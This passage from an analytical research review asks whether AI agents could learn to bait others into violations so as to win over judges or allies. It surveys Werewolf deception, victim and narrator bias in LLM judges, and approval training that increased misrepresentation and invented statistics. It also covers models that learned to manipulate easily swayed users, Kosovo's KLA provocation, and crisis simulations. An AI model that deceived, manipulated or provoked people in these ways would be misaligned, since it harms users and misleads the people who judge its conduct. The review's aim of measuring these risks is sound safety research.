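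This resembles an induced violation rate, but it compares two whole ways of playing rather than a suspicious act with a neutral one. Ye and colleagues attribute the errors to better concealment. A Witch who can't identify the wolves will sometimes poison the wrong player even if nobody has tried to make her. These measures also don't show whether voters punished her afterwards, which is what would benefit a baiter.

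*Beyond Survival* (2025), a test of how well models choose Werewolf strategies, includes a case where a model uses an opponent's real mistake against her but did nothing to cause it. The one remaining wolf faces the Witch, the Guard and an ordinary villager. The Witch has just revealed herself and poisoned a player. DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the wolf and choosing from a list of options, decides to pose as a villager and attack her "reckless poisoning", so that the others will think she isn't the real Witch and vote her out.

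An agent would be baiting if it provoked another player into a harmful act and then used that act to turn the group against them. In Werewolf, it might hint to the Witch that an innocent player was a wolf, wait for her to poison him, and then ask the village why she had killed one of its own. Existing models are capable of each part, but the studies here don't show one agent learning to combine them.

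A reasoning trace in *Even More Deception* (2026) comes closest in spirit to baiting. An agent that the study labels malevolent wants the village to eject an innocent player called ASAY. ASAY responded to the accusation by objecting and threatening to have the agent ejected instead. The agent plans to use this protest as evidence of ASAY's guilt by presenting it as panic and "classic wolf behavior".

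Protesting a false charge isn't a violation, though, and the agent is deciding what to do with a protest that has already happened. To show provocation, the researchers would need evidence that the agent accused ASAY in order to get a protest. They would also need a rate from many games, including games in which nobody accused ASAY, since some innocent players sound defensive anyway.

### Tactics that the models already had

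People have written a great deal about Werewolf and Among Us, so a language model may accuse innocent players before anyone trains it on the game. Prompts can also supply tactics. The wolves' instructions in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) suggest posing as the Seer, accusing villagers and pressing harder once others suspect an opponent, so an agent that follows them hasn't discovered these tactics itself.

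The training methods differ in how much the agents had to discover for themselves. The 2023 agents could only choose among actions that a language model proposed, and some of their training opponents had instructions to accuse others to create chaos. Ye and colleagues supplied expert advice, including how a wolf can impersonate the Seer. Sarkar and colleagues used no human games, but they started from a model trained on human text that already made counter-accusations when playing an impostor. Comparing successive rounds for the 2025 Llama agents shows which kinds of statement became distinct during training, although the model may have been able to produce them beforehand.

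Training can reinforce baiting even in a model that already baits. If a model baits in one game out of a hundred before training and in thirty afterwards, the reward has reinforced the tactic. To measure this, researchers would need to count baiting by the same definition before and after training, and also in a model trained for equally long on a game where votes don't affect who wins.

*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) offers another way to trace where a tactic came from. It adds a Jester, a player who tries to draw suspicion onto himself. After each game, a language model writes short lessons about what worked and what to avoid, and the next game's Jester reads them before playing. The model's parameters don't change, so the lessons are a plain-language record of what it learned between games. If a wolf kept similar lessons, it might write that accused villagers tend to panic and get ejected for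 it. Researchers could then check whether it began provoking villagers only after writing that lesson.

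## Language models trained on the approval of judges and audiences

When a language model trains on a judge's scores, approval is the whole reward, whereas in Werewolf winning a vote is only one step towards winning the game. Such a model can learn baiting only if the judge favours whoever looks like the victim and training on the judge's approval changes the model's tactics.

Unlike the referee in the football example, who missed the first shove, a judge who reads a full transcript can see the provocation, so d is high in the payoff model. Baiting then benefits the baiter only if the judge overlooks or forgives the provocation, or hears the story from the baiter, who can leave that part out.

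### People think better of victims

Jordan and Kouchaki (2021), in *Virtuous victims*, gave people one of two versions of a story. In the first, a student called Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them, Gabrielle, looks something up on Sarah's iPad. The second adds that Gabrielle later broke in and stole the iPad. Sarah does the same things in both versions, but people who read about the theft rated her about half a point higher for morality and trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 9. Jordan and Kouchaki call this the virtuous victim effect.

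They ran 17 experiments with 9,676 participants in all. Across six stories, the average effect was again about half a point. It was largest, at about one point, in a story about rape. In a story about a man who keeps making sexual advances after a woman asks him to stop, it was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

Jordan and Kouchaki think people see victims as good because this motivates them to help the victim and punish the culprit, which often benefits those who do it, for example by improving their reputation. To test this, they asked participants to imagine working at an advertising agency where staff develop ideas in teams. Some imagined that they had publicly criticised this team system for encouraging the theft of ideas, and others that they had publicly defended it. The critics rated a colleague whose manager had stolen her idea 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than one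 who had lost nothing. The defenders rated the two about the same. A baiter might therefore gain little sympathy from a judge who would find it awkward to admit that anything had gone wrong.

Another experiment tested whether a good character brings a victim more support. Describing the victim as kind and generous raised her morality rating by 3.6 points, people's willingness to help her by 3.0, and their willingness to punish the thief by only 0.6. If these effects scale evenly, the half point that victims gain in morality ratings would add about 0.4 points of help and less than 0.1 points of punishment. Through its effect on perceived character, then, looking like a victim would sway an ally more than a referee. But people also help and punish because of the wrong itself, whatever they think of the victim's character.

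The effect was less reliable when victims told their own stories. It persisted for the stolen idea but was no longer significant for the stolen iPad, perhaps because listeners had more reason to doubt Sarah, who wasn't there when the iPad disappeared. This suggests that baiting has one advantage over feigning harm: if the target commits a real violation in front of witnesses, they don't have to rely on the baiter's account.

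None of the victims in the six stories had provoked the person who wronged them. In the closest case, a classmate brings up a man's gun ownership at a party and then verbally attacks him for it, but the man does nothing to start the argument. The half-point gain therefore applies to innocent victims, and a baiter whose provocation is visible might gain less or nothing.

### Five language models and a broken iPad

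Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, adapted the iPad story for language models. Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, Ariana, who gives it back in one version and breaks it in the other. Five models rated Lucia's morality and trustworthiness, and Liu averaged ten valid ratings for each version:

| Model | Lucia's iPad is fine | Ariana breaks it | Difference |
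|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |

All five models rated the victim higher, four by more than the half point that Jordan and Kouchaki found in people. But the two results aren't quite comparable, because Gabrielle stole the iPad, while Ariana broke it, possibly by accident, and Jordan and Kouchaki found the effect for victims of wrongdoing but not for victims of bad luck.

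Liu gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these differences. Ten runs of the same prompt show how much a model's answer varies by chance, but not whether the model would favour the victim in a different story.

A second scenario, about a sexual assault after a party, was less informative. ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek gave the woman the maximum victim rating of 9.0 even when nothing happened to her, so their ratings couldn't rise when she was assaulted. Claude gave no usable rating of her in either version with an assault, and DeepSeek and Gemini gave none in the version where she had never consented to any intimacy. Liu also reports that Gemini's rating rose by 1.1 points, but its ratings of 6.9 and 9.0 differ by 2.1.

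A baiter needs a ruling against someone else, and even a large, reliable effect of this kind would fall short of that. A judge can think Lucia is admirable and still decide that Ariana doesn't owe her a new iPad. Liu asked the models about Lucia's character but did not ask them to settle a dispute between her and Ariana.

### When only one side tells the story

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they had and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 of these posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to decide. The models blamed only the other party in 55.6% of cases. The forum's own verdicts also lean towards the narrator, so this figure alone isn't evidence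 of bias.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed the posts slightly to see what changed the verdicts. In one version, the narrator adds that the other person has behaved like this before, which makes the narrator look like a repeated victim. This had the largest effect of the three additions meant to shift blame onto the other party, but it changed only 10.6% of verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather, changed 7.5%, and the models gave a different verdict about 8% of the time when they judged the same post again. Mentioning past behavior also gives the judge real information, since someone who keeps doing something is more likely to be at fault for it.

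Adding a statement that the narrator didn't think they had done anything wrong raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A baiter that protests its innocence to a model might therefore do worse than one that just describes what the target did.

When one person provokes another and the second retaliates, the obvious verdict is that both are at fault. The edits changed 50.6% of verdicts that blamed both parties, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed only the other party. When verdicts of any kind changed, they mostly moved towards blaming the other party alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the large share of posts in which the other party does seem to be at fault. Still, a baiter who can't hide the provocation may be able to escape its share of the blame by telling the story a little differently. This is a guess, because the study didn't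 look at provocation separately.

The way the researchers asked for a judgment affected the models' answers more than most of the edits did. In a sample balanced across the four kinds of blame, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to give a verdict before explaining it. This fell to 9.2% when they saw only the post, with no instruction to judge it, partly because they often gave advice without blaming anyone. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable.

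According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, ELEPHANT, found that models affirmed both sides of the same conflict in nearly half of cases, depending on which side they were given. This is better evidence that a model favours whoever is telling the story, because at least some of those answers can't be right. A narrator can also begin the story at the target's outburst and leave out the provocation, which puts the model in the position of a referee who saw only the retaliation.

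Two other studies suggest why a model might not check what came before. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a model that flatters its users with one that doesn't. The flattering model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often and was much less likely to suggest considering that person's point of view. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations. They used words like "maybe" and "possibly", but in 63 of 72 responses they built the answer around a single interpretation.

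### When the judge hears both sides

A judge that reads both accounts can still be biased. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes, inheritances and child custody, each with two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always received both accounts in full. The prompt labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side", and the researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts to separate the effects of both from the merits of the case.

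Both models favoured whichever side the user claimed. For GPT-4.1, the label shifted the log-odds of choosing a side by an average of 9.3, enough to take the chance that the model backs a party in an otherwise evenly balanced dispute from under 1% to over 99%. The effect on Qwen was larger. However, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party instead. It worked better to show each model the answer that a copy of itself gave when the parties had labels such as Person D and Person Q. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

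This is a preference for the person asking rather than for the victim. In most training with a judge, neither competitor is the judge's user, and neutral names should prevent the problem. It could return if a competing agent writes a first-person complaint to the judge.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty language models play jurors with various political outlooks and make 432,000 decisions about defendants with different backgrounds and courtroom statements. The match between a juror's background and the defendant's affected decisions more than any other single factor, with jurors more lenient towards defendants like themselves. A baited target would be in the defendant's position, so if a judge model plays a character, baiting might work against some targets and fail against others who behaved the same way.

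### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on approval changes a model's tactics. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

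For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated audience members then chose which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would like. GPT-4o-mini played each member as a character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou kept the more popular message and trained the model to reproduce it, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

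Afterwards, the trained and untrained models competed for the audience's choice on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked their messages for several kinds of misconduct. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Type of misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
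| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |
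| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although nobody had asked for it and the instructions discouraged much of it. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. El and Zou call the invented numbers "disinformation", but the check only detected figures that weren't in the source.

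Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, from about nine to 13 messages in 1,024. The paper's summary also combines results from different runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again. Invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The tactics that approval training favours may therefore depend on the audience.

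Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou's significance test treats these choices as independent, but each of the 38 participants made many of them, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

### Why these models couldn't bait anyone

The audience's choice is closest to a verdict reward because a third party's decision determines which message the model learns from. But the audience didn't decide who had wronged whom. The two competing messages promoted the same product or candidate, or reported the same article, and neither responded to the other. q was zero in the payoff model because no opponent could retaliate.

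The campaign statements come closest to attacking an opponent. One described its candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and as resisting "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward. The later version presents the candidate's side as the victim of an attack, and simulated voters seem to have liked statements of this sort. That would be closer to a false accusation than to baiting. El and Zou didn't count how often the models attacked opponents, and they checked for populism by looking for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken".

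Their method would also have been slow to teach a rare tactic. Suppose one message in 100 uses the tactic, and it wins 60% of the time against messages that don't. Among 1,024 pairs, about 20 messages would use it and 12 of those would win, compared with ten by chance. The tactic's share of the training examples would rise from 1% to 1.2%. If researchers repeated the process ten times and the model copied its examples exactly, the share would reach about 6%, and a tactic that the model never tried would stay at zero.

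Real training doesn't match this exactly. One round of selection can at most double a rare tactic's share, but the rate at which Qwen invented numbers in social media posts nearly tripled. Perhaps the model learned from the winning posts that readers like specific details, and then invented more of them. A model might generalise in the same way from mild goading to real provocation, but only if it had an opponent to goad.

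### Manipulating users and counterparts

A year before El and Zou's study, Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better ratings. When only a small minority of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to target those users and behaved normally with the others.

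Baiting could be selective in the same way. A model that learned to recognise short-tempered opponents could provoke only them, and a test with calmer opponents would not detect the baiting. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, though, the user was both the judge and the target of the model's manipulation, so the model had no reason to make anyone else look bad.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, in which language models bargain with each other. A model that pretended to be desperate got better deals. This pretence is sometimes close to feigned harm, but the researchers prompted it, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn the tactic from its payoffs. The pretence also worked directly on the other negotiator, with no third party to pity the model and rule against its counterpart.

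*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) describes a debate between several models before a judge. The prompt tells the models that only one proposal can win and that the losers will be removed from the platform. After each round, every model receives the judge's comments. In one version the judge is fair, in another it consistently favours certain models, and in a third the models vote on which proposal is worst. The competitive pressure comes from the prompt, and the fair judge scores proposals for qualities such as correctness and clarity. To give the models a reason to bait their opponents, an experimenter would have to make the judge penalise bad conduct and then train the models on its rulings.

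### From a sympathetic judge to a learned bait

People favour innocent victims, and Liu's results suggest that language models may too. The studies of models as judges don't isolate whether a judge would rule against one party in a dispute because the other looks like a victim, even when the apparent victim started it. The clearest biases they found favour the person telling the story or asking the question, and a judge with either bias could reward a false accusation as easily as baiting.

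Training on approval has also produced misconduct that nobody asked for, at least in small models writing single messages. A model can influence an audience directly by inventing a statistic, but baiting also requires an opponent to react with hostility. El and Zou's models had no opponents, so their results don't show whether training on approval would teach a model to provoke one. The proposed test with a judge model would have to give the trained model an opponent that can be provoked, and check that easier ways of pleasing the judge don't keep it from learning to bait.

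## Allies who help whoever was attacked: interventions, Diplomacy and crisis simulations

An ally has to commit money, weapons or soldiers to help whoever was attacked, whereas a judge gives up almost nothing by ruling on an argument. The ally therefore considers its own interests first, and it may send less than the victim hoped for, arrive after the worst of the fighting, or stay away.

An ally may also help a side that it knows provoked the attack. It might want to protect civilians who had no part in the provocation, weaken the attacker, or keep its reputation for defending victims. A referee who catches a provocation penalises it, but such an ally may overlook it, so getting caught can hurt the baiter less than in the payoff model.

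### The moral hazard of intervention

In 2005 the UN General Assembly endorsed a responsibility to help protect populations from genocide and ethnic cleansing, by force if peaceful means fail. Kuperman (2008) argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that this norm works like an imperfect insurance policy. Insurance creates moral hazard when protection against a loss makes people more willing to risk it. The owner of an insured car might park it somewhere cheap and unsafe, or even arrange for someone to steal it.

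Kuperman's argument about weak groups has four steps:

1. When a state massacres a group, it is usually retaliating against an armed challenge by some of the group's members. Harff and Gurr, whom he cites, found such a challenge in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988.
2. Most vulnerable groups don't rebel, because they would probably lose and their civilians would suffer.
3. The prospect of outside help makes rebellion look cheaper and more likely to succeed, so some groups rebel that otherwise wouldn't.
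4. The state retaliates against civilians, and help usually comes too late or is too weak to prevent it.

Kuperman (2007) adds in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that the process reinforces itself, because interventions that help some rebels win encourage others to rebel.

Like the car owner, rebels can respond to insurance in two ways. Some take a reckless risk without baiting anyone, for example by seceding in the hope that outsiders will deter the state or rescue them. Others bait the state by attacking officials so that it will retaliate against the rebels' own civilians, which Kuperman calls fraudulent.

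Kuperman borrows his logic from deterrence theory, in which a group challenges a threat when it expects to gain more by doing so than by giving in. In a minimal formal version, rebels who can't win alone rebel if pV > C, where p is the chance that intervention brings victory, V is what victory is worth to them, and C is how bad they consider retaliation. With made-up values of V = 10 and C = 3, rebellion is worthwhile if p is above 30%. But the leaders who decide to rebel are often not the ones who die. If they give civilian deaths so little weight that C falls to 1.5, rebellion is worthwhile if p is above 15%.

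The same prospect of intervention should make the state hold back, leaving the baiter nothing to exploit, but Kuperman lists several reasons why it may not. For instance, each side may misjudge the chance of intervention in its own favour, or the state may accept the risk to discourage other groups from rebelling.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

Kuperman tests the argument on two wars in the former Yugoslavia, using interviews with at least a dozen leaders from each of the groups that rebelled. Bosnia's Muslim leaders had seen Serb forces kill thousands of people in Croatia after it seceded in 1991, and Bosnia was even less well armed than Croatia. In early 1992 they agreed at least twice to divide the republic into ethnic cantons, a plan that might have averted war, but backed out within days each time. They declared independence in March, and Serb forces soon held about 70% of the territory. The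 war killed an estimated 100,000 people, most of them Muslims, and ended in 1995 with a division similar to the one the leaders had rejected.

Most of the leaders told Kuperman that they had expected Serb retaliation and knew they couldn't defeat it alone. They thought foreign governments that recognised Bosnia would then defend it. They expected to lose several thousand lives first, which they considered tolerable. But the United States had recognised Bosnia partly as a bluff to deter the Serbs, and decisive help took more than three years to arrive.

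This looks more like taking a reckless risk than baiting. The leaders wanted independence for its own sake, and until recognition came they tried to avoid provoking violence, because provoking it would have damaged their image as victims. Kuperman argues, however, that they later intended their militia to provoke enough Serb violence to bring in the West.

Kosovo is a clearer case. Its Albanians lost their autonomy in 1989, but for eight years most followed Ibrahim Rugova's policy of passive resistance. In late 1997 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began shooting Serbian police. Belgrade responded with a campaign against the rebels that killed several hundred civilians in 1998. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, and after 11 weeks Belgrade withdrew its forces from Kosovo.

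KLA leaders described the provocation openly. Emrush Xhemajli, one of its founders, said the KLA's attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "show its real face". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, recalled that as more civilians died, "the chances of international intervention became bigger", and that the KLA knew this. The forces that killed civilians were responsible for those deaths, whatever the KLA intended.

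NATO was aware of the problem. In 1998 it said it didn't want to become the rebels' air force, and minutes of its governing council described the KLA as "the main initiator of the violence", but NATO still bombed Yugoslavia. A referee with the same information might have penalised both sides.

Belgrade had partly learned from Bosnia. According to Kuperman, its forces were relatively restrained at first, apparently to avoid triggering an intervention, and in October 1998 they accepted a ceasefire under threat of NATO air strikes. The KLA used the pause to reoccupy territory and resume its attacks, and the Serbian campaign then resumed too. But the worst violence came after NATO began bombing, when Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000. The KLA's attacks help to explain the violence that led NATO to intervene, but much of the later killing may have been a response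 to NATO.

### How strong is the case?

*Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes sceptics who point to possible errors in blaming intervention for civil violence and offer other explanations. Kuperman's own account shows where these objections are strong.

Most of Kuperman's evidence about motives comes from interviews after the wars. A rebel who won may describe a desperate gamble as a clever plan, and a leader whose people suffered may prefer to blame foreign promises. Kuperman checked the interviews against press reports from the time and the accounts of political opponents. A 1993 report described a plan by Kosovo Albanians to start a guerrilla war and wait for Western forces to join in. It appeared nearly five years before the rebellion, so hindsight can't explain it.

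The rebels also had other motives. Earlier accounts of Kosovo emphasised frustration with passive resistance, especially after the Bosnian peace agreement left Kosovo out, and the weapons that became available from neighbouring Albania in 1997. Kuperman replies that light weapons gave the KLA the means to carry out its plan but no hope of beating the Serbian army. He didn't directly test whether frustration was a cause, because he thought the evidence for his own explanation made this unnecessary. But people can be both frustrated and calculating, and strong evidence that rebels hoped for help doesn't show they would have stayed peaceful without it. Most of the Bosnian leaders said they would still have seceded, though only after arming themselves better and building more foreign support. Xhemajli said that without international backing the KLA would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years,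 while still trying to win that backing.

The rebellion's timing doesn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict a rebellion at about the same time. Ibrahim Berisha, a founder of Rugova's party, told Kuperman that Western threats against Belgrade became more serious in 1996 and 1997, and the weapons arrived in 1997.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Bosnia and Kosovo were neighbours with the same opponent, and outsiders eventually intervened in both. Kuperman presents them as illustrations and says more cases are needed to find where the argument applies. Of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups in 1995, only 22 were in violent rebellion at a moderate level or higher. A worldwide norm can't by itself explain why only those 22 were, although the groups' chances of getting help also differed.

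Scholars also disagree about the first step of the argument, that most mass killing is retaliation. Kuperman notes that Western disputed this claim in a 2005 work. Kuperman also cites research that found mass killing was 18 times more likely when both the guerrilla threat and popular support for the guerrillas rose from moderate to high. He concedes that atrocities could instead drive people to support the guerrillas.

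The evidence is therefore good that some KLA leaders baited Belgrade, but much weaker on how many rebellions the norm causes overall. The KLA's reward was the removal of Serbian rule rather than something it received for each retaliation, so if Kuperman is right, this is a human example of baiting under outcome reward. Kuperman also accepts that interventions have saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other massacres, so the moral hazard alone doesn't show that intervention does more harm than good.

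Some proposals try to keep protecting civilians while reducing the incentive to provoke attacks. *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It* recommends that outsiders avoid humanitarian intervention that would help rebels unless the state has attacked civilians. A state could then fight rebels without facing intervention as long as it spared civilians, but the rule would still reward rebels who provoked a massacre. *Authorising Humanitarian Intervention* argues that requiring approval from multilateral bodies also minimizes moral hazard. One plausible reason is that a baiter would have to win over several governments instead of one sympathetic ally.

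### Winning support in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy gives AI players a chance to recruit allies. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. All units are equally strong. An attacking unit supported by a second unit dislodges a lone defender, but if a neighbour supports the defender, the sides are equal and the attack fails.

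In Diplomacy, a neighbour might help a player who was attacked because it doesn't want the attacker to grow, or because it expects a favour later. It doesn't have to think the attacker did anything wrong, since attacking is a normal part of the game. The nearest thing to a violation is a broken promise. A baiter could leave a province undefended to tempt a neighbour into breaking a promise not to take it, then use the betrayal to persuade a third player to help. The baiter would lose out if the third player shared the spoils with the attacker instead.

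Meta AI introduced two Diplomacy agents in 2022: Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages. *AI Finds A Way* collects observations from expert players. When Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, it relied mainly on its navy early in the game. One expert said that this committed it fully to one alliance and made a strong pitch to its preferred partner. Diplodocus tried to win an ally by showing commitment, not by getting attacked. Another expert observed that Cicero had learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase, but this isn't evidence that it provoked attacks.

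More recent studies use general-purpose language models. In the benchmark from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the model under test plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each model plays 20 games. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2 without negotiation but only 0.65 points higher with it, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Players can help a power under attack, but the final score doesn't show who provoked whom or why anyone helped.

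*SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label 1,864 messages for features such as conditional offers and references to other players' intentions. The paper says DeepSeek-R1 tended to make one-sided proposals and "provoke conflict". That could be an ordinary lack of tact. To call it baiting, the researchers would have to show that the provoked player attacked, that the provocation made the attack more likely, and that a third player then helped DeepSeek-R1.

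*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models with people by sorting their messages into more detailed categories, such as plans for a move. Such labels could help find suspicious messages, but an invitation to attack may look like any other discussion of plans until someone compares it with the orders that follow. None of these results documents a model that provoked an attack to gain an ally.

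### Simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an influential early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which eight language models each ran an imaginary country. Over 14 simulated days, the models responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five kinds of model tested were prone to sudden escalation, and GPT-4-Base, which had no training on human feedback, escalated most.

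With eight nations in the simulation, third parties could in principle have sided with a victim. But the reported results cover how far nations escalated, not whether being attacked first brought a nation any help, so they don't test baiting.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Behaviour also depended on deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one.

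After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. These models might therefore be easy to provoke, but the figure includes opponents that would have kept escalating anyway, so it isn't an induced violation rate.

In Payne's simulation, no third party can reward the side attacked first. In one scenario, the prompt describes three allies and four regional partners who are watching and may change sides, but these countries exist only in the text and can't act. The scoring also discourages baiting. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, so a leader who goaded its rival into going further than it did would lose territory. The simulation shows escalation but doesn't test baiting. Payne suggests studying alliances and crises with more than two parties.

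Explaining a moderate opening move, one model wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep its rival guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact". Payne's text credits this to Gemini, but according to the footnote it comes from a game Claude played against itself. The instructions had described the leader as unpredictable, and the quoted passage doesn't mention an ally who would punish the overreaction. It shows that a model can consider provoking a rival, but not that it would do so to win help.

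Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, divided equally among four models:

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
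| Two players who know there are 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

In the three-player version, the bystander can't help the victim because the first attack ends the game. Being attacked while doing nothing is also the worst possible outcome, so no player has a reason to invite it. This game, too, shows escalation but doesn't test baiting. Chupilkin interprets the higher war rate with three players as support for the theory that additional powers make conflict more likely, but much of the increase could come simply from having one more potential attacker. If all players attacked independently at the same rate, a 65% chance of war between two would become about 79% among three.

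Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured violations that an outside power might hold against an attacker. In 90 simulated crises involving several nations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to strike civilian targets at least some of the time. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so Llama would presumably be easier to bait. Although other nations were present, the study's four measures cover only strikes and the harm they would do to civilians, not aid to the country attacked. They can't show whether being attacked first helped that country, so this study doesn't test baiting either.

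*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) examines coercion between allies. Eight models take six roles in a dispute over Greenland, and the researchers use the models' choices to estimate what each model appears to value in each role. These estimates might show which models are quick to coerce a partner. They aren't a test of baiting, because they don't establish whether a coerced partner could gain from outside help or whether a model would provoke coercion to get it.

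Payne, Chupilkin and Drinkall all used existing models and didn't train them on the results of the games. As in Werewolf, a model that provoked an attack could have been using a tactic it already knew, here from histories of wars that began with a provoked attack.

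## A reinforcement learning experiment to test for baiting

Unlike language models, agents that start training as random networks learn nothing from human text, so any tactic they use must come from their training. Researchers have built small simulated societies in which such agents punish one another for breaking rules. A few changes would make one of these societies suitable for studying baiting, although none was built for that purpose.

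### Berry worlds where agents punish one another

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put 16 agents in a grid world of red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the berries, the faster it grows, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so the others can see who has been planting what.

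Agents punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 points and removes the agent from the world for 25 steps.

Each agent also has a classifier, a separate network that learns what the group punishes. Whenever one agent has another within range, the classifier uses a single image from just before the decision to predict whether the first agent will fire. It learns from every agent's decisions, as if all agents heard about each one instantly. Agents get a small bonus for firing when their own classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't.

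Over 20 training runs, agents with the classifier were better at settling on one colour than agents without it, and they earned more in total even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. The number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used the beam. Agents with the classifier also earned more in ten runs of a second game, about cleaning up pollution. The norms weren't always good, though, since in some runs the group settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

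The classifier's input is a single image, which shows an agent's colour but not what others did to that agent earlier. It therefore has much the same limitation as a referee who sees only the retaliation. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier given short video clips might support different norms.

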